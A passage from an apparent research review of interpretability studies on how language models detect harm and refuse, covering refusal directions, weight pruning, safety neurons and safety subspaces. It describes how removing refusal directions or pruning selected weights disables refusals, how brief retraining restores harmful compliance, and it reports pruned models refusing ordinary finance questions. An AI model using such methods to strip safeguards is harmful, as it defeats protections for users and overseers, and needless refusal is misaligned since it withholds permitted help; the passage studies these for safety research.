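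When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, the refusal rate on the test set fell from 25% to zero, but the model's moral judgement score barely changed (0.73 compared with 0.75).

A model can also recognise harm without refusing when a prompt is designed to get past its safeguards. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from Qwen2's harmfulness representation. It correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) similarly found middle-layer attention heads that kept signalling harm even when the model failed to refuse.

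### From particular dangers to a refusal

In a 2025 study on its website, Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team traced the steps between recognising harm and refusing in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. They trained an interpretable substitute for parts of the model, built from features like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the first word of the answer.

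One test prompt asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product on its own, but mixing them produces a toxic gas, so it has to consider the two words together to recognise the danger. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the model's computation back from the "I".

They found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, which were active mostly on ordinary text. These features activated more general ones that responded to many kinds of harmful request in conversations with a user. The general features then activated refusal features deeper in the model. This resembles the division between detection and refusal heads in Chu and colleagues' experiments, and the roles that *SAFEx* assigns to experts, but it adds a middle stage that combines signals about many specific dangers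 into a general one.

Even that general stage involved several dozen features, which consistently influenced refusals across 200 varied harmful prompts and formed several loose groups. The graphs leave out how attention patterns form, which the team identifies as an important gap, so attention heads may cause some of the effects that the graphs attribute to features.

The same study suggests that the refusal directions in earlier work may represent harm in general, not refusal. Zhao and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite about their own refusal direction. Both could be right, because a "refusal direction" is the difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, measured at a particular token and layer. That difference may mostly represent harm at one token and mostly refusal a few tokens later.

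Anthropic's team also found very few refusal features when it trained the dictionary of features only on text like that used in pretraining, the first stage of training. The team suggests that a model learns about many kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects them to a general signal and a refusal. This finding is weak support by itself, because a dictionary trained on text with few refusals is unlikely to include many refusal features.

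Reblitz-Richardson tested the idea more directly by following OLMo-3 through its training. The direction that separated refused from answered requests after training had a similarity of only 0.155 with its counterpart before chat training, compared with 0.757 for the three-dimensional subspace that represented moral content. In this model, the later training built most of the refusal direction but largely reused what the model had already learned about morality.

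Refusal in OLMo-3 also seems to use little of that moral content. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the model's activity between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping more dimensions of the moral subspace increased the effect on moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what swapping a single harm direction achieved. About three quarters of the activity that influenced refusal lay outside the moral subspace. In Llama, however, refusals depended on moral content more broadly.

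### Separate directions can still be connected

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, examined Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The model distinguished harmful from harmless requests mainly in its middle layers, while the change that accompanied a refusal was largest in the last layers. The cosine similarity between the two directions did not exceed 0.10 at any layer, but nearly perpendicular directions can still affect each other, as Wollschläger and colleagues' refusal directions did.

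When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 for one token, refusal words became more likely in the next few layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. Adding it at every token the model generated made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of harmless requests. A random direction of equal size made it refuse about 13% of the harmful ones. The harm signal therefore influences refusal over the course of the written reasoning rather than within a single pass through the layers. This may not apply to models that answer without writing out their reasoning first.

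The refusal direction had almost no effect in Sarvam, changing at most one answer in five. A direction can separate refusals from compliant answers very well simply because it encodes a result that other components have already computed.

### Withholding an answer

A preliminary study by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, compared how widely recognition and refusal are spread through the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions that it normally answered correctly. When a statement before the question implied that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48%, roughly chance.

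A feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model had not lost the information. But the attention heads that normally carry that option forward no longer attended to it reliably. Goel and colleagues traced this to one feature, which is usually active when the model detects harm and offers something else instead. Suppressing this "refuse and redirect" feature raised accuracy to 93%.

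Suppressing a harm-detection feature on the correct option did not consistently have the same effect. Goel and colleagues raised accuracy to 81% by activating that feature on the wrong option, but they had to make changes at more layers. They suggest that harm detection may be spread over more of the network than the response to it. Alternatively, they may have found only one of several harm features. In either case, searching from the response would lead to a more compact mechanism than searching from the recognition of harm.

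### The weights that complying depends on

Orgad and colleagues studied what a model needs in order to write a harmful answer once refusal no longer prevents it. Their method, Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), works as follows:

1. They collect harmful answers to 412 requests from a version of the model that no longer refuses.
2. They score every weight with the signed version of SNIP and list the weights that most support those answers.
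3. They score every weight on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, and take the most important ones off the list.
4. They set the weights that remain on the list to zero.

The researchers used another 100 requests to decide how long the lists should be. Where possible, they chose the settings that preserved the most factual knowledge while keeping the harmfulness score below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

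The final lists contained between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights in each of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights. Wei and colleagues had removed nearly 3% of the weights in Llama-2, but they were looking for weights that support refusing, so the two figures don't conflict.

Pruning might reduce harmful answers only by making a model refuse more, so Orgad and colleagues also tested models whose refusals they had disabled and whose answers they had started for them. In this hardest test, on 150 new requests, pruning cut Llama's harmfulness score from 0.67 to 0.35. The two pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46, compared with about 0.65 for the intact models on a similar set of requests. Since the models could not easily refuse, pruning must have impaired their ability to comply, but two of the three kept much of that ability. Across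 five other kinds of test, in which the models could still refuse, the reduction ranged from 32% to more than 99%.

Pruned models that could not refuse often produced repetitive or incoherent text in response to harmful requests, although they answered general-knowledge questions as coherently as before. Pruning random weights had almost no effect, and pruning the next-ranked weights had less effect than pruning the selected ones, especially in the hardest test and in the Qwen models.

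### One set for many kinds of harm

Harmful answers, such as malware code and hate speech, have little in common on the surface. To find out whether they depend on the same weights, Orgad and colleagues repeated the search with one category of harm at a time and tested the pruned model on another. They excluded any request that belonged to both categories, such as one for malware that steals personal data.

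Removing the weights found using one category of harm substantially reduced harmful answers in nearly all the others. The sets of weights for different categories also overlapped consistently, but they shared almost nothing with the weights for answering trivia questions. Some of the weights must therefore support something that many harmful answers have in common, though the experiment doesn't show what. It could be a representation of harmful content or a general ability to continue with an answer that the model has learned to avoid.

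Orgad and colleagues also tested whether their method, B-TAP, would isolate any ability they chose. They used it to look for weights behind factual knowledge and found no comparable set, because the ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy. B-TAP evidently does not isolate every ability. But factual recall is a demanding comparison, because models use it for almost everything, including harmful answers. A narrower ability, such as writing recipes or legal letters, would be a closer match to harmful compliance and might well separate as cleanly.

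Emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one narrow area makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations, also depended on a small set of weights. Removing weights found with one kind of bad advice often reduced the misalignment caused by another. Removing the weights for harmful compliance only occasionally reduced emergent misalignment, so harmful compliance and emergent misalignment seem largely distinct.

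### Refusing without complying, and complying without refusing

If damage to a system impairs one ability and spares another, the first may simply be more fragile. A double dissociation rules this out by also showing that different damage impairs the second ability and spares the first. The term comes from studies of patients with brain injuries.

Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between complying and refusing. They also tested whether the models could classify a request as harmful or harmless and explain why. The detection score in this table averages accuracy on harmful and harmless requests, so guessing would score 50%. Another model graded the explanations from 1 to 5.

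| Model | Weights removed | Harmfulness of answers | Refusals | Detection | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.55 | 85% | 98.5% | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | for complying | 0.04 | 99% | 84% | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | for refusing | 0.73 | 6% | 80% | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 0.17 | 100% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | for complying | 0.00 | 100% | 89% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | for refusing | 0.78 | 4% | 81.5% | 3.7 |

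The models refuse and can barely comply without one set of weights, but comply and barely refuse without the other. This contrast is very clear. The harmfulness scores are not strictly comparable, though, because the researchers had to write the start of the answers for the models that still refused.

Recognition is less cleanly separate. Removing the weights for complying reduced Llama's advantage over guessing in detecting harm by about 30%, mainly because it labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%. Removing the weights for refusing did somewhat more damage. Qwen then failed to identify 37% of harmful requests, and Llama tended to answer a harmful request when it should have explained the danger. These weights therefore contribute to recognising or reasoning about harm as well as to the response.

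Orgad and colleagues also searched for weights specific to detecting harm. In Qwen, they could impair detection while leaving most other abilities intact. In Llama, detection, factual knowledge and coherence declined together, which suggests that recognising harm in that model depends on general language processing.

The sets of weights for the four abilities barely overlapped, with Jaccard values below 0.033. This is weaker evidence that complying and refusing use different components, because the researchers took those two sets from opposite ends of the same ranking, so no weight could appear in both. A different selection method found a second set whose removal also stopped Llama's refusals, and the two refusal sets had only 0.02% of their weights in common.

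### A few layers or half the network

To find which layers account for these weights' effect, Orgad and colleagues removed only those in a continuous run of layers. They looked for the shortest run whose removal gave a harmfulness score within 0.05 of the score from removing the whole set.

| Model | Layers in total | Shortest run for refusing | Shortest run for complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 5 | 16 |
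| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 6 | more than 24 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 7 | more than 32 |

Orgad and colleagues conclude that refusal works like a gate at one point in the network, while the ability to comply is spread more widely. However, their search for refusal started with a much larger set of weights. It used Wei and colleagues' method, which removes about 2,600 times as many weights as B-TAP, the method used for complying. If those weights were spread evenly, five of Llama's 32 layers would still contain roughly 400 times as many as the entire set for complying. Refusal is therefore concentrated in fewer layers than complying but involves many more weights.

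Disrupting one of several steps can be enough to stop a refusal, so the short run of layers identified for refusal may not be the only layers involved. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copying a four-layer block of feed-forward weights into another model transferred only a small part of the refusal behaviour.

### When complying becomes separable

Before chat training, the ability to comply with harmful requests may not be in a separable set of weights. Orgad and colleagues could reduce harmfulness in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B by only 47.5% before accuracy on trivia questions fell by more than five percentage points, compared with 92.2% in the chat version.

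Orgad and colleagues could look for the training stage responsible in OLMo-3-7B, because its developers released versions from throughout its training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness achieved with a loss of at most ten points of trivia accuracy. In both tests, they started the models' answers for them, and in the second they also disabled refusals.

| Latest stage of training | Refusal possible | Refusal disabled |
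|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | not tested |
| Mid-training | 55% | not tested |
| Training on long texts | 78% | not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference learning | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse more, raising the refusal rate from 46% to 96%. Much of the benefit disappeared when the model could no longer refuse. Orgad and colleagues could substantially impair compliance itself only after preference learning. They call this concentration of harmful compliance in fewer, more separable weights "mechanistic compression", and suggest that training first adds a mechanism for refusing harmful requests and later reorganises the mechanism for complying with them.

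Ten points is a generous allowance for a model that answers only about 44% of the questions correctly to begin with. With a limit of five points, the reductions with refusals disabled were 39%, 83% and 73% for the last three stages. The jump after supervised fine-tuning remains, but the final stage no longer adds to it. The comparison can't show that learning from preferences in particular caused the jump, because each version had also had more training than the one before. Orgad and colleagues say a controlled experiment would be needed to settle this.

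Other models fit the same pattern. Mistral-7B-Instruct was trained to follow instructions but had no explicit safety training. With its refusals disabled, pruning reduced harmfulness by only 40% and lowered general ability by up to ten points. Among the Qwen2.5 chat models, harmful compliance was easier to separate from general ability in larger models. The two were inseparable in the version with 1.5 billion weights, separable with a significant loss of general ability in the one with seven billion, and most separable in the two largest.

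### Side effects and recovery

Pruning had side effects that matter for the claim of separate mechanisms. Among general abilities, following instructions suffered most. The pruned models also became more cautious, and Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the weights for complying normally suppress refusal. Caution increased most on harmless topics close to ones that models learn to refuse. After pruning, Llama refused 70% of ordinary questions about personal finance, up from 2%, but the Qwen models still rarely refused them.

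The pruned models also kept much of the knowledge behind harmful answers. Training them on just 30 harmful examples largely restored their ability to comply, though some of the new answers had the format of a harmful answer but little usable content. A judge model rated how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions, and it scored the pruned and retrained models lower than models that were retrained without pruning.

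Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights are necessary, not sufficient, for harmful compliance. The quick recovery limits the claim of necessity to the model as it was when they pruned it, because a few examples were enough to build another route from the same knowledge to a harmful answer.

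## Do different datasets and search methods find the same components?

Orgad and colleagues found two sets of weights in Llama-3.1-8B that overlap by only 0.02%, yet removing either one stops most refusals. If a few fixed components handled harmful requests, a second search should find roughly the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues call this criterion convergent identifiability. Under their strict definition, searches that use different harmful datasets, even datasets about different kinds of harm, should ideally find an identical region of the model.

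### Ten datasets for each search

Li, Su and colleagues repeated several published searches. SNIP and Wanda, which Wei and colleagues adapted to safety, select individual weights. The safety-neuron search by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues selects rows and columns of weight matrices. NLSR, a method for restoring safety after further training, selects entries in the small matrices that low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds to a model. The last search by Li, Yao and colleagues selects whole layers.

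For each of the first four searches, the researchers used ten datasets of equal size, with 128 to 2,000 examples depending on the search. One was the dataset from the original study. The other nine were samples from a large public collection of harmful questions. They then divided the number of components that all ten searches selected by the number that any of them selected:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

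They also ran each search on ordinary instructions, removed the components it selected from all ten sets, and measured the overlap again.

| Search | Unit | Models | Ten-way overlap | After removing components for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | weight | 4 | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | weight | 4 | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons | row or column | 4 | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
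| NLSR | LoRA entry | 3 | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

NLSR's lowest figure, 0.01 for Mistral-7B, is the least informative. LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to a frozen weight matrix, and many different pairs of matrices have the same product. Two training runs could therefore change the model in the same way even if their small matrices had almost no large entries in common.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

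Suppose two searches each pick a random share $q$ of a model's $N$ weights. On average, $q^2N$ weights are in both sets and $(2q - q^2)N$ are in at least one, so the expected overlap is about

$$\frac{q^2N}{(2q - q^2)N} = \frac{q}{2 - q}$$

For two sets of 1%, this is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.5%. For ten sets, the corresponding figure is

$$\frac{q^{10}}{1 - (1-q)^{10}}$$

which is about $10^{-19}$ when $q$ is 1%. Ten random sets would almost certainly have no weight in common, even in a model with billions of weights. SNIP's overlap at the same cutoff in Llama-2-7B was 0.29, so the searches clearly detect something that persists from one dataset to another.

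An overlap of 0.29 also allows more agreement than it seems to. Imagine that each search returns 100 weights, of which 80 are common to all ten searches and 20 are unique to that search. The overlap is 80/(80 + 10 × 20), or 0.29, although any two searches agree on 80% of their weights. More generally, if ten sets of equal size have an overlap of $J$, the share $c$ of each set that is common to all ten must satisfy

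$$\frac{10J}{9 + J} \le c \le \frac{10J}{1 + 9J}$$

The share of each set that is common to all ten is at its upper limit when each remaining weight appears in only one set, and at its lower limit when each remaining weight is missing from only one set. At the 1% cutoff, this share is between 31% and 80% for SNIP and between 60% and 93% for Wanda. Li, Su and colleagues describe the overlaps as low to moderate, which is fair if the standard is an identical region, but all ten sets could still have a large part of their weights in common.

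Much of the core that every search finds is not specific to safety, and the more safety-specific components vary more with the data. If 60 of the 80 common weights in the example also matter for ordinary tasks, removing them leaves 20 common weights and 200 unique ones, and the overlap falls to 0.09. The safety-neuron search showed a similar drop in Llama-2-7B, from 0.62 to 0.16. Some stable safety-specific components may remain, since an overlap of 0.16 would still allow a common core of up to 66% in sets of equal size.

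The results for different cutoffs are also hard to reconcile with a region that has a definite edge. If 3% of the weights formed such a region and SNIP ranked them first, the overlap should be highest near a 3% cutoff, because a looser cutoff would add weights roughly at random. In Llama-2-7B, SNIP's overlap instead rose from 0.29 at 1% to 0.33 at 3%, 0.36 at 5% and 0.42 at 9%. Wanda's also rose, from 0.57 to 0.72. Li, Su and colleagues mention that a safety region may be a rough area without a precise boundary, which would fit this pattern.

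### Adding the unfamiliar dataset last

Adding more sets can't increase the overlap, because it can't add to the components shared by all sets or reduce the total number found. If the searches have located a fixed region, the decline in overlap should level off regardless of the order in which the datasets are added.

Li, Su and colleagues tested this with the safety-neuron search on Llama-3-8B, after removing the components for ordinary tasks. When they started with the original study's dataset and then added the nine samples from the public collection, the overlap seemed to settle, and the last sample lowered it by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. Both orders end at an overlap of 0.19 because they include the same ten sets, so the nine samples alone must have had an overlap of about 0.25.

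The nine samples were almost identical in average meaning, as measured by a separate model that converts text into vectors. The original dataset differed from them only slightly, but its set of neurons was clearly different from theirs. The first order therefore gave a false impression of convergence. It showed that more samples of the same kind of question would change little, but not that the search had found a region independent of the data. The test included only one dataset from a different source, so it can't show whether the overlap would keep falling with a third or fourth source.

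Other searches used one category of harm at a time. For SNIP and Wanda, categories with more similar questions tended to produce more similar sets of components, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. Those figures come from only five categories, and the lowest ones could be due to chance. For safety neurons, with 12 categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28, so how similar the questions are in meaning explains little of the variation in overlap.

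### Looking for the safety layers again

The safety-layer search has two stages, and only the first replicated. Li, Su and colleagues repeated that stage, which compares vectors for normal and malicious prompts, with nine new sets of harmful questions in four models. The vectors for the two kinds of prompt diverged in the middle layers each time, but this doesn't show which layers refusal depends on.

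The second stage sets the exact boundaries of the safety layers. The researcher multiplies the weights in a range of consecutive layers by a constant and counts how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The researcher then extends the range one layer at a time, repeating the count. If scaling up safety layers makes the model more cautious and scaling up other layers dilutes the effect, refusals should peak when the range reaches the last safety layer. In models whose weights are scaled down instead, refusals should be lowest there.

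The original code for counting refusals was not available, so Li, Su and colleagues counted them with a phrase search and with GPT-4 as a judge. Neither method reproduced the published number of refusals for the unaltered Llama 2. In Phi-3, the minimum seemed to be at the last layer, which did not match the published boundary.

The missing code could explain those failures, but not the differences that appeared when the researchers kept the GPT-4 judge and changed the questions. They used the original 731 questions and two new sets of the same size. In Llama 2, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, with more than one peak on each new set. In Llama 3, they fell at layers 13, 16 and 28. Phi-3 had no clear minimum on either new set. GPT-4's labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of answers, so poor judging is an unlikely cause. The boundary seems to depend on the questions, at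 least when located this way.

### Two methods, two sets of rows

Li, Su and colleagues applied the same search method to different datasets. Eswar and colleagues also applied two methods, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients, to the same prompts. They used both methods to find the rows that support compliance, which they then zeroed to increase refusals.

In Llama-3.1-8B, both methods found rows that raised refusals, but they mostly found different rows.

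| Topic of harmful prompts | Refusals, LRP rows zeroed | Refusals, integrated-gradients rows zeroed | Overlap of top 1% of rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 82% | 84% | 5.9% |
| Crime | 91% | 84% | 5.7% |
| Adult content | 49% | 54% | 4.6% |
| Medical | 74% | 58% | 4.7% |
| Legal | 48% | 54% | 4.1% |

Across all four models in the study, the overlap was between 3% and 6%. The model in the table has 1,376,256 rows, so each top 1% list contains about 13,760. An overlap of 5.9% means the two lists share about 1,530 rows, or 11% of each list. Two random lists of this size would share about 138. The methods therefore agree much more than chance would predict, but nearly 90% of the rows in each list are missing from the other.

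The choice of rows within each layer also matters. When Eswar and colleagues zeroed the rows that LRP selected for hate, the model refused 81.4% of hateful requests in that run, up from 48.8% for the unaltered model. Zeroing random rows in the same layers lowered refusal to 27.4% on average. The gap of 54 percentage points between the two results therefore overstates the effect of zeroing the selected rows, which raised refusal by about 33 points.

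Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal occupies a redundant subspace, in which many small sets of rows are enough to produce it. The result supports this, but it doesn't establish which rows are responsible, because the 1,530 shared rows might account for much of the effect of both edits. The researchers also chose the number of rows separately for each edit. For hate, they zeroed 2% of rows with LRP and 0.5% with integrated gradients, so the overlap of the top 1% is not the overlap between the sets they zeroed. A cleaner test would zero only the rows that one method selects and the other does not.

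Two sets of rows that each make a model refuse when zeroed could be successive steps in one process that leads to compliance, rather than backups for each other. Their positions in Llama-3.1-8B fit this account. Integrated gradients placed 40% of its top rows for hate in the first third of the layers, while LRP placed 44% in the last third, so the early rows could supply information that the late rows use. If so, an experimenter can intervene in several places, but the model has no backup mechanism.

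### Does the topic matter more than the method?

The same selector can also find different rows for different harms. With LRP in Qwen3-8B, the top rows for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, and those for medical and legal requests by 0.287. The overlap between a topic in one pair and a topic in the other was at most 0.13. The pattern was similar but weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

Eswar and colleagues suggest that refusal is organised by type of harm, but the pattern could also reflect how often the model already refused each type of request. Before any editing, Qwen3-8B refused 65% of the hateful requests and 36% of the criminal ones, but only 4% of the medical and 1% of the legal ones. The rows for hate and crime may therefore be involved in refusals the model already tends to make, while the rows for medical and legal requests had to produce refusals it rarely makes. This might also help explain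 why Orgad and colleagues, who studied compliance with requests that models normally refuse, found more in common between types of harm.

In this model, the method affected the component lists more than the topic did. The LRP lists for hate and crime overlapped by 0.445, while the LRP and integrated-gradients lists for hate overlapped by only 0.049. Whether a study appeared to find a shared mechanism would therefore have depended on whether it compared topics using LRP alone or compared the two methods on a single topic.

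### A repeatable search can still be wrong

Searches can easily agree without finding components that matter. For example, a selector that always returned the first 1% of a model's rows would have a perfect overlap of 1 on any pair of datasets. Eswar and colleagues tested whether repeatable selectors find components that matter. They ranked the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by their importance for ordinary text, once with eight passages and once with 128, and compared the lowest-ranked 30% from each ranking. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked 30% from the 128-passage ranking and measured perplexity, which should stay low if those rows are unimportant. The intact model's perplexity was about 11.

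| Selector | Overlap between the two samples | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.76 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 830 |

The two most repeatable selectors did by far the most damage, because they marked essential rows as dispensable. Zeroing the rows with the highest mean activation in the refusal experiment cut refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%, although the aim was to raise them. The comparison is a little unfair to mean activation, which doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the result shows that a search can return the same components every time and still miss the relevant ones.

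This affects how to interpret the study by Li, Su and colleagues, in which Wanda had the highest overlap of any search. One of the two factors in Wanda's score, weight size, is the same for every dataset, so part of the ranking is fixed before the model reads any prompts. SNIP's gradients depend on the prompts and answers, so its rankings can vary more. Eswar and colleagues used a version of Wanda that scores whole rows, so their results may not carry over exactly, but Wanda's higher overlap is still not evidence that it comes closer to the components responsible for refusal.

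The same caution applies to the best evidence for a stable set of neurons, which comes from *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *NeST* trains a linear classifier in each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then selects the feed-forward neurons with unusually large positive weights in that classifier. It reports an average overlap of 90.2% between sets found with different harmful datasets, and 76.8% when only the classifier's random starting point changed. These figures compare two sets at a time, which always gives an overlap at least as high as a ten-way comparison, but 90.2% is still far above any overlap that Li, Su and colleagues found.

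One likely reason for the agreement across harmful datasets is that the harmless prompts stayed the same. They were reasoning questions, which differ from harmful requests in style and subject as well as intent. A neuron that responds less to reasoning questions than to other text could help the classifier on every harmful dataset, even if it has nothing to do with harm. Repeating the search with several harmless datasets would show how much of the agreement depends on using the same harmless prompts.

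Behrouzi and colleagues also trained only the neurons they had identified in ten text models. This cut the success rate of disguised harmful requests from 44.5% to 1.1%, nearly matching the result of training every weight. Training these neurons is therefore a good way to add refusals, but the result doesn't establish that the neurons produced refusals before the training.

### Is there a separate safety subspace?

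Different sets of weights might have something in common that counting shared components would miss. A subspace, or set of directions, can involve every weight in a matrix and still have few dimensions. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a subspace in five Llama and Qwen models.

They subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's to find how chat training changed each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the change each one accounts for. The first $k$ directions, written as the columns of a matrix $U_k$, form the candidate safety subspace. They also built candidates from models that they had trained only to respond safely.

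Next, they trained the chat models further, either on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change $\Delta$ that lay in the candidate subspace:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{chat}} + U_k U_k^{\top} \Delta$$

The subspace contained about the same share of the change from harmful training as of the change from training on mathematics, and no more of either than a random subspace of equal size would. A subspace specific to safety should contain more of the change from harmful training. The leading directions affected behaviour somewhat more than random ones, but they did so for both kinds of training. In Llama-3.2 1B, harmful training raised a harmfulness score from 2.80 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping three quarters of the directions gave a score of 3.66 with the leading ones and about 3.55 with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that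 any training changes the model most effectively along the leading directions.

They also trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the change that lay in the candidate subspace. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability, so it did not selectively remove the harmful part.

A safety subspace might exist somewhere else, so the researchers then compared the main directions of different changes without choosing a candidate first. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ contain the main directions of two changes, with $k_1$ and $k_2$ directions each, the overlap is

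$$\frac{\lVert Q_1^{\top} Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)}$$

The numerator sums the squared dot products between every direction in one group and every direction in the other. The result is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular. The largest overlap was between harmful training and mathematics in the chat models, and between safety training and mathematics in the models trained only for safety. One might expect safety training and harmful training to overlap most, since they push a model's refusals in opposite directions.

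Results were similar in the residual stream. Vectors from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with vectors from mathematics problems.

This is good evidence against a broad region that only safety uses, but the measure could easily miss a narrow one. If two subspaces have 100 directions each and differ in only one, their overlap is 0.99. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is a single direction among thousands, so it could strongly affect refusals but barely change the overlap. The paper's earlier title was *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, and adding "Linearly" narrowed the claim. Safety might also depend on combinations of activity that no linear subspace describes.

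### Three readings of the disagreement

The sets that these searches return overlap much more than random sets would, but they still differ substantially. Three explanations could explain this, and each makes different predictions. There may be no fixed set of safety components, in which case each search describes how the model handles the particular prompts used. There may be many interchangeable sets, any of which can control refusal. Or there may be one true set that current methods are too noisy to identify.

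| Explanation | As datasets grow larger and more varied | Two effective methods on the same data | Changing one set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fixed set | overlap keeps falling | may disagree | affects mainly prompts like those used to find it |
| Many interchangeable sets | overlap may stay low | disagree, with similar effects | affects many kinds of harmful prompt |
| One set, noisy methods | overlap rises | agree more as methods improve | affects many kinds of harmful prompt |

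The first explanation predicts both the drop in overlap when Li, Su and colleagues added the original dataset last and the failure to find one boundary for the safety layers. They suggest that the components involved in safety may be distributed and may change with the input. Ponkshe and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. But if each set described only its own prompts, changing it should have little effect on other prompts, and two studies show that something in these sets generalises. Changing the rows that Eswar and colleagues selected for hate and crime also raised refusals on a separate benchmark, and Wei and colleagues nearly eliminated refusals of instructions they had not used in their search.

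Noise must explain some of the disagreement. In the test on ordinary text, Eswar and colleagues took the 10% of rows ranked lowest by LRP on smaller samples and compared them with the lowest 10% on 128 passages. The overlap was 0.51 for eight passages and 0.81 for 64. Some of this rise was inevitable because the 128 passages included the smaller samples, but larger samples probably also make the rankings more reliable.

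Noise can't be the whole explanation, however. It should affect comparisons between topics at least as much as comparisons between methods, since changing the topic also changes the prompts. In Qwen3-8B, the lists for hate and crime agreed about nine times as well as the lists from two methods on the same prompts. LRP and integrated gradients therefore differ systematically in which rows they select, and more data would not make them agree. One method might be biased towards the wrong rows, but both produced large increases in refusals.

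The best explanation for that result, and for Orgad and colleagues' two nearly separate sets of refusal weights, is probably that many interchangeable sets exist. Other selection methods have found more sets that work. For example, *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that briefly training a selected 1% of the weights cut the success of attacks on unsafe models by more than 50%. A successful edit does not show that only the chosen weights would have worked.

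The sets are probably not full backups for one another, though. Removing under 3% of the weights nearly eliminated Llama-2's refusals, so whatever remained could not replace them. Methods for making safety more robust suggest the same. In *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), researchers disabled a model's safety neurons, trained the rest of the model to respond safely, and then restored the neurons. A single round made attacks that disable safety neurons ineffective. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a similar method that repeatedly suppresses the neurons currently most important for safety. These methods show that other neurons can take over if training forces them to, but a model that already had adequate backups wouldn't need this training. Ordinary models may have partial backups, as the experiments on attention heads suggest, and several separate points where an intervention can interrupt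 the process.

Overlap alone can't show how these possibilities combine, because it doesn't measure what the components do. Li, Su and colleagues leave the question of how overlap relates to actual safety to future work. A direct test would take the ten sets from one search, disable each in turn, and measure refusals on all ten datasets. If every set worked equally well on every dataset, a developer could use any of them to control refusal, despite the low overlap. If each worked mainly on the dataset that produced it, the search would be finding features of the data. Disabling only the components that all ten sets share, and then only those unique to one set, would show which of them matter.

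## Do the components stay the same across training methods, languages and fine-tuning?

Changing the prompts or the search method tests whether researchers can find the same components twice in one finished model. A fixed set would also have to pass harder tests: models with the same architecture would refuse through the same components regardless of training method, requests in Thai and English would depend on the same components, and those components would keep their role after further training.

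### Three ways to teach refusal

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares three ways of teaching a base model to refuse: supervised fine-tuning; reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, which adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful; and ORPO, a form of preference learning. It applies each method to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, then uses activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to look for the components that cause refusal.

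They began with whole layers. While the model processed a harmful prompt, they replaced the residual stream at one layer with its value from the harmless prompt, and calculated

$$\Delta = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}} - L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

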